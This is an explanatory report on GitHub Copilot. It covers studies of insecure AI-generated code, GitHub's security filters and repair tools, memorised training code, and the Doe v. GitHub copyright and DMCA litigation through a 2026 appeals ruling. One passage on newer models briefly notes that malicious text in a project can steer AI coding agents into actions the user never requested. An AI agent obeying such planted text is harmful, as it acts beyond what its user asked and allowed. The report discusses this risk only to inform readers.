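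In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, such as encrypting a message or adding a record to a database. On four of the five tasks, the 33 people with an AI assistant wrote insecure answers more often than the 14 without one. They were also more likely to believe their code was secure. False confidence could do as much harm as the flaws themselves if it leads programmers to skip a check they would otherwise have made.

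The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. *Lost at C* tested only C, and Perry and colleagues found mixed effects on their one C task. Their other tasks often depended on knowing a security rule, such as which encryption method to use, and a student without an assistant might look up the rule instead of accepting plausible code. Their participants also had to ask the assistant for code in a separate window and copy it across, which is closer to using a chatbot than to using the completions Copilot offered at the time. Only 14 of them worked without the assistant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a weaker model is unlikely to explain the worse result, since Perry and colleagues used the more capable one.

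### Flaws in real projects

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) studied published code rather than laboratory tasks. They searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript files whose comments or project descriptions credited an AI tool, and found 733, of which 672 came from Copilot and the rest from two competitors. They ran two scanners on each file, then checked the warnings by hand to remove false alarms and flaws in code that a human had written.

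In one study, researchers found security weaknesses in 200 of the Copilot-generated files they examined, or 27.3%. The rate was 29.5% in Python and 24.2% in JavaScript. In an earlier version of the study, the overall rate was about 36%, a figure that other papers still cite.

This is the best available estimate of how often Copilot's flaws reached published code in 2022 and 2023, but its sample is unusual. Most programmers don't label the code that Copilot wrote, and those who did mostly worked on small, little-known projects. Experienced teams may catch more flaws before publishing. Fu and colleagues also had no comparable human-written files, so the 27% could be higher or lower than the human rate.

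The weaknesses also varied in seriousness. Of the 628 the researchers counted, 233 were of types on MITRE's 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous. The most common type, 18% of the total, was using random numbers that an attacker could predict. Predictable numbers are dangerous in a password-reset link but harmless in a dice game, and 16% of the Python files came from games. The total also includes code that never runs and functions called with the wrong number of inputs, which are usually ordinary bugs.

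### GitHub's filters and fixes

GitHub's documentation makes users responsible for the security of the code they accept, but the company has also tried to reduce the number of flaws. In February 2023 it added a filter to Copilot that uses AI to block some common insecure patterns as the programmer types. GitHub said the filter targets passwords written into code, SQL injection, and access to files outside the permitted folder.

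The replication by Majdinasab and colleagues provides a rough independent check of this filter. The share of vulnerable programs fell from 45% to 21% across those three weaknesses, and from 36% to 30% across the other nine. An effective filter would produce this larger fall, although changes in the CodeQL checks could explain part of it. The filter still missed many vulnerabilities. In a simple task that recorded a share purchase in a database, 19 of 27 completions were open to SQL injection, a higher proportion than in 2021.

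GitHub also offers tools that look for flaws after the code is written. Code scanning runs CodeQL on a repository and reports possible flaws, and Copilot Autofix suggests fixes for them. Copilot code review comments on pull requests before anyone merges them.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar repair using Copilot Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. They chose 90 of the insecure files, containing 295 weaknesses, and tried three instructions. Chat's built-in "fix" command removed 19% of the weaknesses. Asking Chat to check the code for a security weakness and fix any it found removed 32%. Including the scanner's warnings in the request removed 55%.

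The test shows that Copilot repairs flaws much better when another tool has already found them, which is how Autofix works. Even the best instruction left almost half the weaknesses in place, so a programmer should not assume that asking Copilot to "fix" code has made it safe. The researchers judged success by running the same scanners again, so a repair could count even if it removed the warning but not the flaw.

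### Are current models safer?

GitHub has replaced the models these studies tested, so they cannot show whether the rate of flaws has fallen since 2023. Newer models are much better at security work when asked to do it. Michels and colleagues note that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, arguing that a model that can find and exploit flaws better than most people should not be generally available. Such a model could also help programmers remove flaws before they release their software.

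A model that can find a security flaw may still write code that contains it when the programmer asks only for working code. In an early study of ChatGPT that Majdinasab and colleagues summarise, the model could recognise weaknesses but still wrote code that contained them. Michels and colleagues give examples of security failures in applications built with AI, but they do not measure how often such failures occur.

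A good score on the 89 scenarios from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* would not prove much about today's Copilot, because the scenarios have been public since 2021 and may now be in the models' training data. A convincing test would need new tasks, human programmers attempting the same ones, and a record of which model wrote each answer. It would also need to cover agents, which can run a scanner on their own code and fix the problems it finds before a person sees the result. Malicious text in a project may also steer agents into doing something the user never asked for, a risk that *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) examines in AI coding editors.

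## Does Copilot violate the rights of the programmers whose code it learned from?

No court has found that Copilot violates these programmers' rights, but most of the question is still open. In September 2026 a US appeals court rejected a claim that Copilot illegally strips authors' names and licence terms from their code. The court did not decide whether Copilot infringes copyright. A claim that Copilot's makers broke the terms of open-source licences is still before a lower court.

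### Code without its licence

Much of the public code that Codex learned from comes with conditions. An open-source licence lets other people use and change the code, but it commonly requires attribution. In the appeals court's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Eric Miller (2026) explains that attribution means including the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code. Credit may be all that programmers receive for code they give away. Including the licence also lets the next user see what they may do with the code. Some licences, for instance, require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code too.

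Copilot sometimes reproduces code without the copyright notice its licence requires. In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, typed the prompt "sparse matrix transpose, cs_". Copilot returned a function that closely matched one from CSparse, his library for matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Davis's licence requires copies to keep his copyright notice, but Copilot's output omitted it. Alex Graveley, the engineer who created Copilot, replied that the code was similar but different. Such near-copies became central to the lawsuit.

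GitHub's own research suggests that such cases are rare. In 2021 its engineer Albert Ziegler checked 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 employees. An automatic search flagged 473, or 0.1%, for overlapping with the training code. After Ziegler set aside duplicates and trivial matches, such as lists of numbers, 41 quotations remained, about one per user every ten weeks. All 41 appeared in at least ten files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred, so Copilot was mostly repeating code that many programmers had already copied.

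In 2022 GitHub gave a higher figure, saying that about 1% of suggestions contained a passage of more than about 150 characters that matched the training code. Neither figure measures how often Copilot violates a programmer's rights. A match may be a standard phrase that nobody owns, and a search for matching text can miss a copy with changed variable names. Code that appears in many projects may still have an owner, because those projects may have copied it legally by keeping the author's notice. Both figures also describe Codex, which GitHub has since replaced.

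### What GitHub offers in response

GitHub gives users two ways to deal with matches, one of which is a public-code filter. It compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if it finds a match or near match. The filter can miss close copies, as it did when Copilot produced Davis's function even though he had switched it on. GitHub also warned in its documentation in 2025 that the coding agent could produce matching code even when an employer had set the filter to block it.

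Users can instead let Copilot show the match with links to the repositories where the code appears and the licences GitHub found there. This helps programmers who want to give credit, but they still have to add the notice themselves. A popular function may also appear in dozens of repositories under different licences, some applied by people who did not write it.

Microsoft's third measure was a promise, made in September 2023, to defend commercial customers who are sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise covers only customers who use the filters built into the product, and GitHub's individual plans do not include it. It makes Copilot safer for a company to buy, but gives nothing to the programmers whose code Copilot learned from. It even weakens their position, because a programmer who sues a small business over a copied function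 may have to fight Microsoft's lawyers.

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained its models on the prompts, suggestions, code snippets and surrounding context of people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. GitHub says it does not train on stored private repositories, but code from a private repository can enter the training data when someone works on it with Copilot. A contractor who opens a client's code under a personal Pro account could therefore contribute some of it without the client's consent.

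### Four separate legal questions

Programmers could object to Copilot under several parts of US law, and the lawsuit *Doe v. GitHub* tests only some of them.

| Legal question | What it turns on | Position in *Doe v. GitHub* |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Did someone copy protected code without permission? | The programmers did not claim it |
| Fair use | If so, does the law excuse the copying because of its purpose, its extent and its effect on the market? | Not decided |
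| Section 1202 of the DMCA | Did someone remove or alter copyright management information (CMI)? | Rejected for Copilot's output, not decided for training |
| Contract | Did someone break the terms of a licence or of GitHub's user agreement? | Pending |

Copyright management information (CMI) includes the author's name, copyright notice and licence terms attached to a work. Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, forbids people to intentionally remove or alter CMI without authority, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that its CMI has been removed or altered without authority. They break this law only if they also know, or have reason to know, that their action will help or hide copyright infringement.

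The programmers did not claim copyright infringement, which seems odd because copying is the core of their complaint. The law firm Skadden (2023) explained that open-source licences generally do not restrict how people use the code, which makes it hard to call training an infringing use. This explains the lack of an infringement claim over training better than the lack of one over output, because a copy without the required notice arguably falls outside the licence. Registration is another obstacle. Copyright owners normally have to register American works with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and few programmers register code that they give away. Claims under Section 1202 do not require registration.

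Damages under section 1202 can also be much larger. A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, whereas statutory damages for infringement are set per work, however many copies the infringer made. In their original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of 1.2 million Copilot users had received one unlawful suggestion, and that each suggestion violated section 1202 in three ways. At the minimum rate, that comes to 1.2 million × 3 × $2,500 = $9 billion. No court has accepted this method of counting, but the potential damages gave the defendants reason to take the claim seriously.

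### How the case reached the appeals court

Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a federal court in California on 3 November 2022, and asked to represent everyone in a similar position. Besides the DMCA and contract claims, they accused the companies of fraud, negligence, unfair competition and breaches of privacy, among other things.

In May 2023 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of these claims but let the programmers amend many of them. He ruled that they could not seek damages, because they had not identified any instance of Copilot reproducing their own code. They could still ask for an order against future copying, since they had shown a substantial risk of it. The claims for breach of contract and for removing CMI survived this first round, according to a later order from Tigar's court (Northern District of California, 2024).

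The programmers then added examples of Copilot reproducing code that three of them had written. The examples helped them show an injury, but Copilot's output was not quite the same as the originals. This weakened their case because Tigar applied the identicality rule. According to Sinatra (2024), in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, the rule requires the work that has lost its CMI to be identical to the original. The reasoning is that an altered version is a different work, so the absence of the author's name from it does not show that anyone removed the name.

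Tigar dismissed the DMCA claims on this ground in January 2024 but allowed the programmers to try again. He dismissed the claims for good in June 2024. The programmers had cited research on how language models memorise text, but he noted that, in the same research, Copilot rarely repeated memorised code unless given a long extract that closely matched the original.

Other judges had disagreed about the identicality rule, so on 27 September 2024 Tigar certified the question for an early appeal and put the rest of the case on hold. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, accepted the appeal that December. Three judges heard it on 11 February 2026. They were sceptical that the programmers had shown an injury, according to the legal news service MLex, but did not indicate whether they agreed with the programmers about the identicality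 rule.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The court ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026, though it found that the programmers had standing to sue. To have standing in federal court, a person must have a real or imminent injury that the court could remedy. The judges held that the programmers met this requirement because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution.

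The court then considered what it called the "output" theory, under which Copilot violates section 1202 whenever it produces a programmer's code without the CMI. It rejected the theory because the section forbids people to "remove or alter" CMI, and someone who makes a new work and leaves the CMI out "cannot be said to have 'removed' or 'altered' anything" (opinion quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*).

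Davis's function was not part of the appeal, but the court's reasoning can be applied to it. Someone who downloads CSparse, deletes the notice at the top of a file and republishes the rest has removed CMI from an existing copy. Copilot instead generates a similar function token by token, so under the court's reasoning its output never had a notice to remove.

This reasoning is least convincing when the output is verbatim. The complaint alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduces its training code exactly, and under copyright law an exact reproduction is ordinarily a copy, whatever process made it. A programmer whose code is copied this way can sue for infringement instead, and the court said it did not want to turn "run-of-the-mill copyright-infringement claims into DMCA claims".

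The programmers also argued an "input" theory, that the companies removed CMI from the code when they prepared it for training. This theory fits the wording of section 1202 better, because training data consists of copies of existing files, and someone could delete a notice from a copy. But the court found that the complaint did not properly raise the theory, so it treated the theory as forfeited and did not rule on whether it was right. Another programmer could still bring that claim.

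The court asked whether someone had removed CMI from an existing copy, rather than simply confirming the identicality rule, which was the question Tigar had sent up. This is a different test from whether two pieces of code match. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported the companies, acknowledges in its account of the ruling, *Doe v. Github* (2026), that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. If a company published a file that matched an author's original down to the spelling mistakes in the comments, but without the copyright notice, a court could infer that someone had copied the file and deleted the notice, even if a few lines had changed. A programmer who can show only that Copilot's output resembles the original, without facts pointing to a removal, has no claim under the section.

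### The arguments on each side

According to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World that tracks the appeal, the Authors Guild, the Association of American Publishers and other publishers' groups supported the programmers. One argument against the identicality rule is that the law never uses the word "identical". Under a strict version of the rule, a pirate could delete the author's name from a novel, change one sentence and escape liability.

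The law's purpose also supports the programmers. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) describes section 1202 as requiring that CMI be copied along with the work, so that people online know the terms of use. On that view, Copilot causes the harm Congress wanted to prevent, because a programmer who accepts Davis's function has no way to know that a licence applies. In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, 2025), the programmers denied that such a requirement amounted to a general right of attribution.

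The Ninth Circuit's test covers the example of the novel, since the pirate removed the name from an existing copy. It is less helpful to an author who suspects that a company removed CMI before training, because the evidence is inside the company, and the author may have to allege specific facts about the removal before a court will order the company to disclose anything.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that often opposes large technology companies, joined the companies in asking for a narrow reading of Section 1202. Mullin (2026) writes for the EFF in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* that the programmers were trying to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. Copyright has limits, such as fair use, that protect people who quote, parody or build on earlier work. Section 1202 has no fair-use defence of its own,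 as Bersh notes, so a broad reading could expose those people to large damages for leaving out a name.

CCIA (2025) overstated the danger with its example of someone who removes CMI by sharing a meme or altering an image, because that person would be liable only if they also knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide an infringement. The companies have a better argument in the statute's wording. "Remove" and "alter" describe something done to information that is already there, and Congress could have written a duty to include it.

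### How much the ruling leaves open

Open-source organisations stressed that the court had decided little. Duane O'Brien, executive director of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, told Vaughan-Nichols that the court had answered "a narrow question about one provision of the DMCA". The court had not decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences. Karen Sandler, a lawyer who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, warned against reading too much into the decision and pointed out that generating code may still be infringement.

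PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that another AI company, Anthropic, cited the ruling the next day in its defence against music publishers, who accuse the company of removing CMI from song lyrics.

The input theory remains available, but two cases against Meta suggest that it will be hard to win on. In the first, brought by book authors, the judge had already found that Meta's copying for training was fair use. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* held that this defeated the CMI claim as well. Because fair use is not infringement, removing CMI could not have helped Meta to commit or hide infringement. Fair use can therefore defeat a section 1202 claim indirectly, even though the section contains no fair use defence.

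A 3D artist brought the second case, which failed for other reasons in August 2026. According to MLex's *Meta wins dismissal of AI training copyright suit, but amendment permitted* (2026), the judge found that the artist had not plausibly alleged that Meta removed the information on purpose, and that moving files within the company did not count as distributing them. The judge let the artist amend the claim. Neither decision binds other courts, and the first case's finding of fair use rested on the evidence in that case.

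### The contract claims

The two remaining claims in *Doe v. GitHub* are closer to the programmers' original grievance. The first is that all the companies broke the open-source licences by reproducing code without attribution. To win, the programmers will have to show that the licences are contracts that bind the companies, that Copilot reproduced enough of their code to trigger the attribution terms, and that they suffered a loss. Loss is hard to show for people who gave their code away, although a court could order the companies to change Copilot instead of awarding money.

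Fair use complicates this claim too. The companies can argue that if fair use allows them to train on the code, they never needed the licence and never accepted its terms. The programmers can answer that producing output is a separate act from training, so a fair use defence for training would not necessarily cover the output.

The second claim is that GitHub broke its own terms of service. The terms let GitHub store, display and analyse the code that programmers upload, but not sell it. The programmers say that charging for Copilot amounts to selling their code. GitHub can reply that it sells access to a model that learned from the code, and that its terms allow analysis. Because GitHub wrote the terms itself, this claim does not depend on whether the companies accepted an open-source licence. But it is available only to people who have an agreement with GitHub, and not to an author whose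 code someone else uploaded.

By early December 2026, no news outlet had reported either a petition asking the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal or a new ruling on the contract claims. The ordinary deadline for requesting a rehearing passed on 30 September. If nobody requested one, the programmers have until 15 December to ask the Supreme Court to review the DMCA ruling, unless they get an extension.
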